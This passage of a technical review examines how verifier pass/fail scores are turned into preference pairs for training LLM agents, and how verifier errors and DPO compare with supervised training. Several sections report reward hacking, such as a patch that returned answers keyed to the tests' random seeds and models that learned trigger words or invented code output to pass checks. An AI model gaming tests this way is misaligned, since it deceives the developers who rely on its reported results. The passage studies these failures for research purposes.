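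When the task is a question, the program checks the agent's answer against a stored one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this check. AssistantBench, which asks questions about the open web, checks only the answer. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, also checks page addresses and page contents.

### From scores to pairs

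Take two attempts at the same task, with scores $r(\tau_1)$ and $r(\tau_2)$. The general rule is to make a pair with $\tau_1$ as the chosen side if

$$r(\tau_1)-r(\tau_2)\ge m$$

where $m$ is a minimum gap greater than zero. With a pass-or-fail verifier the only possible gap is 1, so every pair consists of a pass and a fail. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues set $m=1$ and keep at most one pair for each state from which they compare alternative actions.

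Two attempts that both pass or both fail are a tie, and developers normally drop the pair. Graded scores produce fewer ties, but they allow pairs in which both attempts failed. In ScienceWorld, an attempt that scores 0.6 would be chosen over one that scores 0.2, although neither finished the experiment. The loss uses only the order, so a pair with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 counts as much as one with scores of 1 and 0. Raising the minimum score gap $m$ removes pairs with close scores but leaves fewer pairs overall. Graded scores can also create false ties. In *Explorer-Zero*, a failed attempt that matched every saved state but missed the final one scores 1, the same as a success.

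When the grader is a language model, two attempts can tie even though one is better. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li et al., 2026) reports that a judge giving whole-number scores tied on 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, reduced the ties. But even with 20 score levels, the judge ranked a successful attempt above a failed one only 77.5% of the time, so many of the former ties would become preference pairs in the wrong order.

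### How many tasks give a pair

Suppose each attempt at a task passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ attempts pass with probability $p^k$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of having at least one of each is

$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k$$

The average number of possible pairs is $k(k-1)\,p(1-p)$. For eight attempts:

| Pass rate p | Chance of at least one pair | Average number of pairs |
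|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 14.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 2.7 |

The pairs from a hard task also tend to share the same chosen trajectory. At $p=0.05$, a task that gives any pairs usually has one pass and seven fails, so the one passing trajectory is the chosen side of all seven pairs.

More attempts at a task raise the chance of getting a preference pair (one passing attempt and one failing), but slowly. Liu, Belli and colleagues show that for hard tasks the number of attempts needed grows roughly as $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that a single attempt passes. A 50% chance of getting a pair takes 14 attempts at $p=0.05$ and 69 at $p=0.01$.

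The formula applies to one task at a time, so the average pass rate of a whole collection doesn't determine how many pairs it yields. If a model always passes half the tasks and always fails the other half, the average is 50% but there are no pairs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a 9-billion-parameter model eight times on each of 1,087 coding tasks. It never solved 138 and always solved 379, which left 570 tasks, or 52%, with both a pass and a fail.

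A task with $p=0$ never gives a pair from the model's own attempts, no matter how many it makes. Partial scores are one way around this. Suppose failed attempts complete no subgoals 50% of the time, one 30% of the time and two 20% of the time. The probability that eight failed attempts all tie is then only $0.5^8+0.3^8+0.2^8\approx0.004$, so there is nearly always a pair, though the chosen attempt is still a failure.

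ETO pairs the model's failed runs with an expert's successful run, which provides a preference pair even for tasks where all of the model's runs failed. The two runs then differ in author as well as outcome, so the loss can fall simply because the model learns the expert's style.

### What verifier errors do to the pairs

Suppose 300 of 1,000 attempts truly succeed. The verifier wrongly fails 20% of these and wrongly passes 5% of the other 700. It therefore passes 240 good attempts and 35 bad ones, and fails 60 good attempts and 665 bad ones.

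Each preference pair combines a random attempt from the passes with a random attempt from the fails. The pair is right if the pass is good and the fail is bad, which has a probability of $(240/275)\times(665/725)\approx80\%$. About 1% of pairs are inverted, with a bad attempt preferred over a good one. Another 12% pair two bad attempts, which trains the model towards whatever got one of them past the verifier. The other 7% pair two good attempts, which trains the model to avoid one correct way of doing the task.

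RFT on the same results would train on the 275 passes, 35 of which (13%) are wrong, so false passes affect both methods. False fails are a bigger problem for preference training. RFT only loses the 60 good attempts that the verifier failed, but preference training can use them as rejected examples.

The mix changes with the difficulty of the tasks, even if the verifier's two error rates stay the same:

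| True success rate | Right pairs | Inverted | Two failures | Two successes | Wrong trajectories in RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 0.6% | 54% | 0.5% | 54% |
| 30% | 80% | 1.1% | 12% | 7% | 13% |
| 80% | 53% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 45% | 2% |

On hard tasks, most of the trajectories that a verifier passes are actually failures, because there are so many failures it could pass by mistake. On easy tasks, nearly half of the trajectories it fails are actually successes, which makes many preference pairs wrong but hardly affects RFT. With these error rates, at most about 80% of pairs are correct, whatever the success rate.

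The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In practice, a bad test gives the same wrong result every time the same behaviour occurs, so errors cluster on particular tasks.

### Wrong solutions that pass

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. One of its curve-fitting functions mishandled missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The unit test covered only the case where both values were missing, so an incorrect patch passed.

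Estimates of how often wrong solutions pass their tests have risen. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies of SWE-bench, a benchmark of GitHub issues. In one, 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, and in the other, 12.75% of all the patches examined were wrong but passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) then strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had screened for quality. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. *TestJack* (2026) writes new tests for each passing attempt. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that TestJack refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passes on five benchmarks.

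Part of the rise comes from more effective searches for wrong patches that pass the tests, so a low rate may only mean that the search was weak. Rajan asked models to write such patches for 49 tasks. With the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%.

A patch that behaves differently from the original fix is not always wrong, though. Rajan also examined trajectories that other developers had used to fine-tune a coding agent. All of them had passed their tests, so the selection was much the same as in RFT. Among 873 whose patches differed from the original fix, 19.4% gave a different result on a case that the issue describes, but a model that reviewed these differences classified only 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes. In a second training set, 5.4% were classified as wrong.

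Passing solutions are less often wrong when the problem is short and self-contained. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 passing single-function patches to LeetCode, a programming-practice site, and only four failed the site's full test suites.

Database comparisons can also miss errors. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (*Veritas*, 2026) took the correct sequence of actions for each of 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, then removed a step or slightly changed an argument. The verifier rejected every altered run on 89 tasks. On another 33, it accepted at least one altered run and rejected 53% on average. On the remaining 24, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes the comparison. The comparison alone determines the score for 23 of these.

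### Correct solutions that fail

Tests also reject good work, mostly because they check for something the task never mentioned. Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. Language models flagged suspicious checks, wrote reasonable alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. A test rejected such a fix on 55% of the tasks. For one task, adding one sentence to the issue raised the model's passes from zero to seven out of eight.

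Models made these judgments. Two of the researchers, who did not see the models' verdicts, both agreed that the task left the requirement open in 33 of 45 flagged checks. The true share may therefore be somewhat below 55%, but it is clearly large. An OpenAI audit cited by Rajan found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that reject correct solutions.

Dong, Ma and colleagues reviewed 150 attempts by agents that use websites and desktop programs, all of which benchmarks had marked as failures. In 10.7% the agent had in fact succeeded, and in another 4.7% the task was impossible or broken. For example, WebArena's checker marked an attempt as a failure even though the agent had correctly listed the five book recommendations it was asked for. The rates varied a lot with the kind of check. Five of 23 WebArena failures were really successes, but none of 24 were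 on WorkArena, which checks records and fields in business software.

These figures make the worked example look realistic, at least for web agents. In the example, 8% of the fails were really successes, close to the 10.7% here. The example also had 13% wrong passes, compared with the roughly 16% of the programs' passes that experts overturned in *AgentRewardBench*.

When a verifier fails correct work, developers can easily blame the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects that the builders of a software benchmark found in their own verifiers, 24 of which caused correct work to fail. The builders had first blamed the model in all but one case.

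### Which errors reach the pairs

A test that rejects every correct patch does no damage to self-generated preference pairs, because a task with no passing attempt produces no pairs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes on 74% of the tasks their model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. The faulty tests on sometimes-solved tasks matter more. GRPO, like building preference pairs, needs both a pass and a fail, and in their training records, 19.5% of the groups of attempts that had both came from sometimes-solved tasks with a faulty test, and only 0.9% from never-solved ones.

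One task that the model sometimes solves is to add a warning about an outdated feature. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence from the original fix. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning. Two used the exact sentence and passed, while four failed only this test. Pairing each of those two with each of those four would give eight preference pairs that teach the model to guess the wording. The common filter of discarding tasks the model never solves would not remove these pairs, because the model sometimes solves this one.

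Tasks the model never solves can still yield preference pairs if an expert's passing run is paired with the model's failed attempts. On most such tasks in SWE-Gym, however, the model's attempts may fail because of a faulty test. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues switched off the faulty checks on 29 tasks, 31% of the failed attempts passed. Some expert pairs on these tasks would therefore label correct work as rejected. Developers who use expert runs this way should probably check the tests first.

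Verifiers written by language models also need to be checked. In *VerifierBench* (2026), between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that failed every attempt, correct or not. If both halves of each pair must come from the model's own attempts, such a verifier produces no pairs, because no attempt passes. But if developers pair those attempts with an expert's trajectory that they assume passes, every correct attempt becomes a rejected example. Running the verifier on the expert's trajectory first would reveal the problem.

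### Training on a faulty verifier

Most experiments on verifier errors use online reinforcement learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic and added errors to a perfect verifier. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Failing correct answers written in a certain format had the same effect, and the model learned to avoid that format.

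Consistent false passes did more damage. When the verifier passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with that word and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and inventing the code's output, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero. The false-pass rate at the start of training did not predict which outcome would follow.

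Naturally occurring gaps in tests have done less harm so far. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on short Python exercises, scoring some models with the original three or so tests per exercise and others with about a hundred. The weaker tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points on new exercises. Nearly half of the falsely rewarded programs in the main experiment were truly wrong. But the untrained model already made the same mistakes, and they did not become more common during training. The weaker tests therefore seem to have rewarded existing errors rather than taught the models to exploit the tests, though larger models and longer training could produce different results.

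Correcting the labels did help on full coding tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained the same model separately on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. The audit removed or repaired tasks whose tests reject correct fixes, and the model trained on the audited set scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks. The model trained on the original tasks got worse after step 30, which suggests that the faulty labels did more than slow learning. A model cannot reliably learn to satisfy a requirement that the task does not state, whereas it could learn the answer format in the arithmetic experiment. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the false passes made no detectable difference, but the benchmarks' own tests also let wrong patches through, which could have hidden an improvement.

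Preference training on a fixed file can reinforce tricks already in the file, though the model has no chance to test new ones against the verifier. Among the passing trajectories that Rajan examined, one patch recognised the random-number seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table. If that trajectory were paired with an honest attempt that failed, DPO would train the model to prefer the trick. In methods that collect new attempts each round, such as ETO, the next model could then produce more such patches.

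## What theory says about a gain over supervised training

Even if every label is correct, training on preference pairs doesn't obviously produce a better agent than imitation. The oldest reason to expect a gain has to do with what happens after an agent trained by imitation makes its first mistake.

### How imitation errors add up

SFT trains a model in the states that the expert reached. After a mistake of its own, the model may be in a state that no expert trajectory contains, where another mistake is more likely. Ross and Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the model $\pi$ departs from the action of the expert $\pi^*$ in the states the expert visits. Let each of $T$ turns cost between 0 and 1, and let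 $J$ be the expected total cost. Then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each turn, and every turn from that mistake onwards counts as failed. The expected number of failed turns is 1.97 over 20 turns and 7.23 over 40, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the failures. If the agent recovered immediately after each mistake, the expected number would be 0.2 over 20 turns and 0.4 over 40.

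Most verifiers don't penalize every turn, though. If the only score is a pass or fail at the end, a failed attempt has a loss of 1 whatever its length. The same agent then fails 18% of 20-turn tasks and 33% of 40-turn tasks, which is slightly less than linear growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes this distinction explicit. In the older analysis, the loss grows with the number of turns times the range of the total reward, so it is quadratic only if that range also grows with the number of turns.

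They also prove a stronger result for the logarithmic loss, which is the one SFT uses. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the model can represent the expert exactly, the shortfall is of order

$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could learn and $n$ is the number of expert trajectories. The number of turns does not appear. To see why, take a policy that departs from the expert somewhere in 2% of trajectories. The chance that it agrees with all of 500 expert trajectories is $0.98^{500}$, or about 0.004%, whether they have five turns or fifty. Training therefore almost certainly rules it out.

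The second assumption often fails for language models, for example when a small model imitates a much larger one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that length then matters again. They measure the squared Hellinger distance between the model's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories. With ordinary next-token training, this distance can be larger than that of the best model of the same size by a factor proportional to the trajectory length. No loss that adds up a separate penalty for each step avoids this, including the losses of online imitation methods. The theorem doesn't cover DPO, which applies a sigmoid to the sum over a trajectory, but this doesn't prove that DPO does better.

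### Whose states the training data contains

The classic remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. The model acts, the expert says what it would have done in each state the model reached, and the model trains on those answers. If $\epsilon$ now measures mistakes in the model's own states, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when mistakes are easy to undo. In Rossi's case, not even an expert could complete the second exchange after the premature tool call, so $u$ is as large as it can be. The agent can still learn from expert advice not to make that call, but it can't learn to recover from it.

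Training on preference pairs with DMPO doesn't necessarily provide the same remedy. Shi and colleagues argue that constraining the occupancy measure steers an agent back towards the expert's path after a mistake. In the imitation methods they cite, the constraint pulls the agent towards the expert, but in DMPO it pulls the agent towards the reference model, which is normally an SFT model with compounding errors of its own.

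More depends on how developers build the pairs. *Agentic-DPO* compares actions only in states from expert trajectories, though it inserts artificial mistakes and corrections into some histories. The paper acknowledges that the method cannot discover the states that the model's own behaviour leads to. ETO includes the model's own failed runs, but only as rejected examples, which show what to avoid in those states but not what to do instead. When both sides of a pair are the model's own attempts, the chosen ones may contain real recoveries, but RFT trains on the same passing attempts, so this gives no advantage over it. Any fixed dataset also goes out of date as the model changes.

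Changing the states an agent trains on can improve it without any preference loss. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained software agents on trajectories in which a teacher and a student took turns at random, with the teacher's action as the label in every state. Their 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified, at least 3.9 and 3.6 points more than students they trained with any other method, including SFT on teacher trajectories that had passed the tests.

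*MobileLLM-R2* (2026) reports a similar effect from letting a teacher finish trajectories that the student had begun. Tool errors fell from 7.63% to 0.99% of the steps that ran a tool, and the rate at which the agent repeated a failed action fell from 74% to 8%. Keeping only the completions that passed a verifier (37.2% of them) removed many of the difficult recovery states and lowered accuracy on multi-turn tasks to 16.50%. RFT filters in the same way, so it may also lose hard cases.

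Training on more of the student's own states doesn't always help, either. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) points out that a teacher's advice can become unreliable in a context the student wrote, because the teacher would never have produced that context itself.

### What a failed attempt adds

An expert trajectory shows one good action in each state, but not whether the alternatives are equally good, slightly worse or bad enough to fail the task. Suppose the expert asks Rossi whether he wants to exchange anything else, and the model might instead look up another item in the order or call the exchange tool. SFT makes both alternatives less probable, since the probabilities must sum to one. A verifier's results could show that the lookup is harmless and that calling the exchange tool too early makes the task fail.

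This information is most useful when a few mistakes cause most failures and the expert never makes them. But a pass or fail result gives at most one bit about all the actions in an attempt, however long the attempt is. RFT also uses part of this information, because fatal actions are rare in the passing attempts it trains on.

### When checking is easier than doing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a maze in explaining why training with a learned reward model often beats DPO on the same preferences. Someone can recognise a good route just by seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one they have to know which way to turn at every junction.

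Learning a reward model and then optimising a policy against it provably gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the preferences directly, if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. With a reference model, the result also requires that the network can represent the optimal policies. Sampling from the policy creates no new preference data, so learning a separate reward model brings no gain in this idealised setting.

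In their experiments, online DPO did beat offline DPO, by a roughly constant 10 to 12 points in win rate, whatever fraction of the preference data they used. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and used DPO for both methods so that only the data differed. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original preferences, and paired the best with the worst.

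They argue that a simple checker takes fewer examples to learn than a complicated policy. Once training has found a simple reward function, it has to search only the policies that are optimal for such functions. They tested this by removing the difference in difficulty in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, online training gained about one point at most. When they scored summaries by word overlap with a stored reference, so that the checker had to contain the answers, online training gained nothing.

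With an executable verifier, developers don't have to learn the checker, but they benefit from the verifier only by running it on new attempts. Swamy and colleagues stress that DPO on a fixed file still faces the full difficulty of learning the policy. They expect the gap between online and offline methods to be even larger on agent tasks. Their argument therefore supports online training over DPO and gives little reason to prefer DPO to SFT.

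In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that checking is easier to learn. They compare methods that imitate $n$ correct solutions with methods that get scores for $n$ of the model's own attempts. RFT counts as imitation here because it uses the scores only to select solutions. Each attempt has a budget of $H$ tokens and gets 1 point for every token after it reaches the correct answer, so faster solutions score higher.

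The result assumes that the starting model's correct solutions vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer (heterogeneity), and that the model has at least a fixed chance of producing a solution clearly better than its own average (anti-concentration). Under these assumptions, every imitation method falls short of the best expert by at least the order of $H/\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case, while a simple method that uses the scores falls short by at most the order of $H/n$. For $H=1{,}000$ and $n=10{,}000$, these gaps are 10 and 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

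Intuitively, a model trained to imitate solutions copies slow ones as faithfully as fast ones. In a test where GPT-2 models had to produce a hidden five-token sequence, reinforcement learning with a trained verifier did better than supervised fine-tuning on correct attempts, and the gap widened as the token budget and the amount of data increased together.

The theorem is less informative when the verifier only returns pass or fail at the end. All correct solutions then score the same, so an expert that always passes has zero heterogeneity and the lower bound on imitation disappears. The method that achieves $H/n$ also differs from DPO. It finds all the reward functions that fit the scores and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of them.

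### Good actions in failed attempts

The DMPO gradient lowers the probability of every action in a rejected run, and lowers the early ones most. In Rossi's case, this includes the correct identity check. Plain trajectory DPO cancels this effect where the chosen run begins with exactly the same text. Once the two runs differ by even a word, later actions occur in different states, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

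The harm this does depends on where the chosen runs come from. Suppose the model has two equally good wordings for the identity check and uses each half the time, while a later action decides the outcome. If the chosen and rejected runs are all the model's own attempts, each wording is equally common among passes and failures, so its training updates cancel over many tasks. They rarely cancel within one task. With three passes and five failures, a wording's share of the passes equals its share of the failures only if all eight attempts use the same wording, which happens less than 1% of the time. Otherwise, training favors one wording even though it is no better. More attempts reduce this noise.

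More attempts don't help if an expert always provides the chosen side of each pair. If the expert uses only the first wording, training on each failed attempt that uses the second makes that wording less probable, even though it is harmless, and no passing attempt raises its probability again.

### When the chosen action also becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even if the chosen and rejected items both become less probable. This is called *likelihood displacement*. The table shows a constructed example with a single pair and $\beta=1$. The last column adds an SFT term, $-\log\pi_\theta$ of the chosen action, with weight 1.

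| | Chosen | Rejected | All other actions | DPO loss | DPO loss + SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Both fall | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 2.48 |
| Only the rejected action falls | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 1.79 |

The DPO loss is the same in the last two rows, though in one of them the model has become half as likely to take the right action. The lost probability has gone to actions that appear in no pair, such as malformed tool calls. With the SFT term, the total loss rises if both probabilities fall, which discourages that outcome.

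If every action had its own adjustable score, the first training step would always make the chosen action more probable. But a language model computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so making a tool call with the wrong order number less probable can also make the almost identical call with the right number less probable.

The weight of the SFT term matters. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, the total in the example would still fall from 1.50 to 1.33 when both actions become less probable. *Agentic-DPO* also uses 0.5, but its $\beta$ is only 0.008, so the SFT term dominates. Removing that term cut a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a tool-use benchmark from 90.9% to 72.5%. This drop is consistent with displacement but doesn't by itself establish the cause. Adding an SFT term also complicates comparisons with SFT, because the preference-trained model then gets additional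 supervised training.

### Style instead of decisions

When the chosen side of a pair comes from an expert, as in ETO, the model can lower the loss by learning the expert's style. *Agentic-DPO* splits an action's log-probability into one part for the decision and another for its form. DPO widens the gap between the chosen and rejected actions, which is the sum of the differences in these two parts.

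If the model can widen the gap through style alone, DPO may teach it little about the decision. Each pair starts with a weight of 0.5 in the gradient. Once style alone has widened the gap to 5, with $\beta=1$, the weight is below 0.007. With SFT, the model also learns the expert's style, but it keeps training on the decision for as long as the expert's action remains improbable.

As a remedy, *Agentic-DPO* presents the same pair in several formats and with different tool names, changing both sides together. It also discards a sampled action if the call is equivalent to the expert's. Neither step removes differences in how the two models write to a customer. Taking both sides from the same model avoids most of the problem.

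### Where DPO and SFT push in the same direction

It may seem that the rejected examples must at least give DPO a different direction from SFT. A proof in *Agentic-DPO* shows that at the start of training they need not. Take one state, with the expert's action as chosen and a random sample from the reference model as rejected. Let $q$ be the expert's action probabilities and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the reference model, which is also the starting model. The gradients with respect to the model's scores for the actions (the logits) are

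$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}-q\right),\qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}-q$$

Suppose the expert takes action A, and the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. SFT changes their scores by +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. In DPO, 50% of the pairs compare A with itself and have no effect, 40% raise A and lower B, and 10% raise A and lower C. The average change is again +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, multiplied by $\beta/2$.

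Lowering the probability of random samples from the model itself has no effect on average, because the effects on likely and unlikely samples cancel exactly. Swamy and colleagues use this fact to show that a linear version of SPIN, a method that prefers expert examples to the model's own samples, has the same expected gradient as SFT throughout training.

The argument extends to a verifier's results. For one task with pass rate $p$, let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the average gradients of the log-probability over passing and failing attempts. Since the average over all attempts is zero, $p\,g^+ + (1-p)\,g^- = 0$, and therefore

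$$g^+-g^-=\frac{g^+}{1-p}$$

RFT follows $g^+$ and plain trajectory DPO follows $g^+-g^-$, which point the same way for each task. If developers use every possible pair from $k$ attempts, the expected number of pairs is $k(k-1)p(1-p)$. The factor $1-p$ cancels, so the expected total gradient from each task is proportional to $p\,g^+$, as in RFT on all passing attempts. On average, DPO's first step therefore has the same direction as RFT's from the same starting model. The only thing the failures can do is make the estimate of that direction less noisy.

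A lasting difference between the methods must come from something these results leave out. One candidate is the choice of rejected examples. *Agentic-DPO* draws four samples, removes any that match the expert's action and keeps the most probable of the rest, rather than a random one. In the example, the average push from each pair becomes +1, −0.93 and −0.07, so nearly all of the downward push falls on the most likely mistake. The paper proves that this still moves the model towards the expert at first, but the direction is no longer the same as SFT's.

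DPO and SFT can also diverge later in training. Once the model has changed, the rejected examples in the dataset are no longer random samples from it, so their effects on the model no longer cancel out. DPO gives less weight to pairs the model already orders correctly, while SFT has no such weighting. The two methods may also differ in their training data or number of updates.

A small experiment in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) is consistent with this account. Feng and Yang trained GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Each preference pair consisted of the correct label as the chosen item and the wrong label as the rejected one, so the pairs contained no information that SFT lacked. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. Each result comes from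 a single run, and the differences are too small to rank the methods.

### What experiments should find

If compounding errors explain a gain, it should be larger on longer tasks and come mainly from states that follow the model's own mistakes. Supervised training on expert actions in those states should then produce a similar gain. If the gain depends on what the failed attempts contain, replacing them with random attempts by the same model should remove most of it.

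Coarse labels should hurt training most in long tasks where one action decides the outcome. In those tasks, comparing two actions from the same state should work better than comparing whole trajectories, but more attempts per task should narrow the difference.

If displacement occurs, the probability of the chosen actions should fall during training, and adding an SFT term should help most in the runs where this happens. A fair test needs a control trained with the same supervised updates but without the rejected examples. If the model has mainly learned the expert's style, its advantage should shrink when developers rename the tools or use the model's own runs as the chosen examples.

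If Swamy and colleagues are right that checking an attempt is easier than producing one, training on new attempts scored by the verifier should help more than further training on the old pairs. The advantage should be larger on tasks that require more planning.

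## Experiments that compare whole trajectories

The best-known experiments on preference training for agents date from 2024 and used small models, mostly Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Those models are now obsolete, so the scores are outdated, but the comparisons between training methods are still useful if the methods started from the same model and used comparable data.

### How ETO explores and trains

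Song and colleagues begin ETO by training the model on expert trajectories for three epochs (passes through the data). The resulting SFT model attempts every training task once, and they pair each run with the expert's run on the same task if the scores differ. The higher-scoring run, nearly always the expert's, becomes the chosen one. They then train the model on these pairs with DPO for three epochs, at a tenth of the SFT learning rate. The new model can attempt the same tasks again and serve as the reference model for the next round, which uses the same expert trajectories.

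ETO was tested in three text environments. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the agent has to buy a product that fits a description, and its score depends on how well the attributes and price match. In ScienceWorld, the agent gets partial credit for completing subgoals. In ALFWorld, it does household chores and is graded only pass or fail. Expert trajectories average 4.9 turns in WebShop, 10.1 in ALFWorld and 14.4 in ScienceWorld. ScienceWorld and ALFWorld also have test sets of "unseen" variations. For example, an agent that practised boiling water may have to boil lead.

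The table gives average scores out of 100 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. In Best-of-10, the SFT agent tries each task ten times without further training, and only its best score counts. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is an older online reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
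| Best-of-10 | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO beats SFT by 4.3 to 12.0 points and RFT by 2.2 to 10.7. Both gaps are largest on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, where RFT hardly improved on SFT. The smallest gain over SFT is in WebShop, which has the shortest tasks. We would expect this if errors compound over longer tasks, but three environments that differ in many other ways can't establish a trend. On ALFWorld, ETO completes eight more tasks than RFT on each test set (96 against 88 of 140, and 97 against 89 of 134). Song and colleagues don't report variation across repeated runs, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

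They also trained Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on WebShop and ScienceWorld, where ETO improved on SFT by 3.3 to 11.0 points, again with the largest gains on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks. They did not report RFT results for these models.

In the Best-of-10 row, ten attempts raised the WebShop score by only 0.7 points over a single attempt, even though the verifier selected the best one. The ten attempts were probably very similar. If RFT drew its successes from samples like these, they added little to the expert trajectories, and more varied samples might have made RFT perform better.

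Scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds of ETO training and began to fall after the third. On ALFWorld only the first round helped, and later rounds left the agent worse than the SFT model. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, since each round reuses the same tasks and expert trajectories. Their main results use the number of rounds at which performance peaked, which was two for WebShop and ScienceWorld and one for ALFWorld. If they chose these numbers by looking at test scores, the reported results slightly overstate ETO's performance.

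ETO also treats a failed run as wrong from its first action, which Song and colleagues list as a limitation. On WebShop, they tried to be more precise by following the expert up to some turn, letting the model choose the next action, and judging that action by the final score. With the usual settings, the average score fell to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ raised it to 62.8, about the same as SFT, and training on both single-action and whole-trajectory pairs gave 64.3. They suspect that the final score was not an accurate enough measure of a single action.

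### ETO without an expert

In a smaller WebShop experiment, Song and colleagues skipped the imitation stage. They had the untuned Llama model attempt tasks at a high sampling temperature, which makes its choices more varied, and compared its attempts with one another by score. The model therefore had no expert whose style it could learn.

| Training without expert trajectories | WebShop score |
|---|---|
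| None | 17.9 |
| DPO on pairs of the model's own attempts | 12.5 |
| RFT | 48.4 |
| RFT, then DPO | 51.2 |

Here the verifier did all the labelling, and preference training alone made the agent worse. Training the agent to imitate its own successes added 30.5 points, and preference training after that added another 2.8. This second stage also gave the model extra updates, so some of the 2.8 points may not come from the failures. A weak model probably has to learn how to complete a task before comparisons between its attempts become useful.

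### Where the verifier enters in DMPO's experiments

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO in the same three environments, with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. As in ETO, the chosen trajectories are the expert's. An SFT model generated the rejected trajectories on the training tasks.

Shi and colleagues do not mention comparing scores when they form these pairs. They say they follow Song and colleagues in using expert trajectories as the chosen side, so they may also have adopted ETO's score check, but the procedure in their paper labels each trajectory by its source. Without a score check, a successful run by the SFT model would become a rejected example. This could happen often, since Song and colleagues' SFT model passed 60% of the seen ALFWorld tasks.

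DMPO trains a model to prefer expert runs to its own, and the verifier grades the finished agents. The results are therefore good evidence about this kind of training, but much weaker evidence about learning from a verifier's passes and fails.

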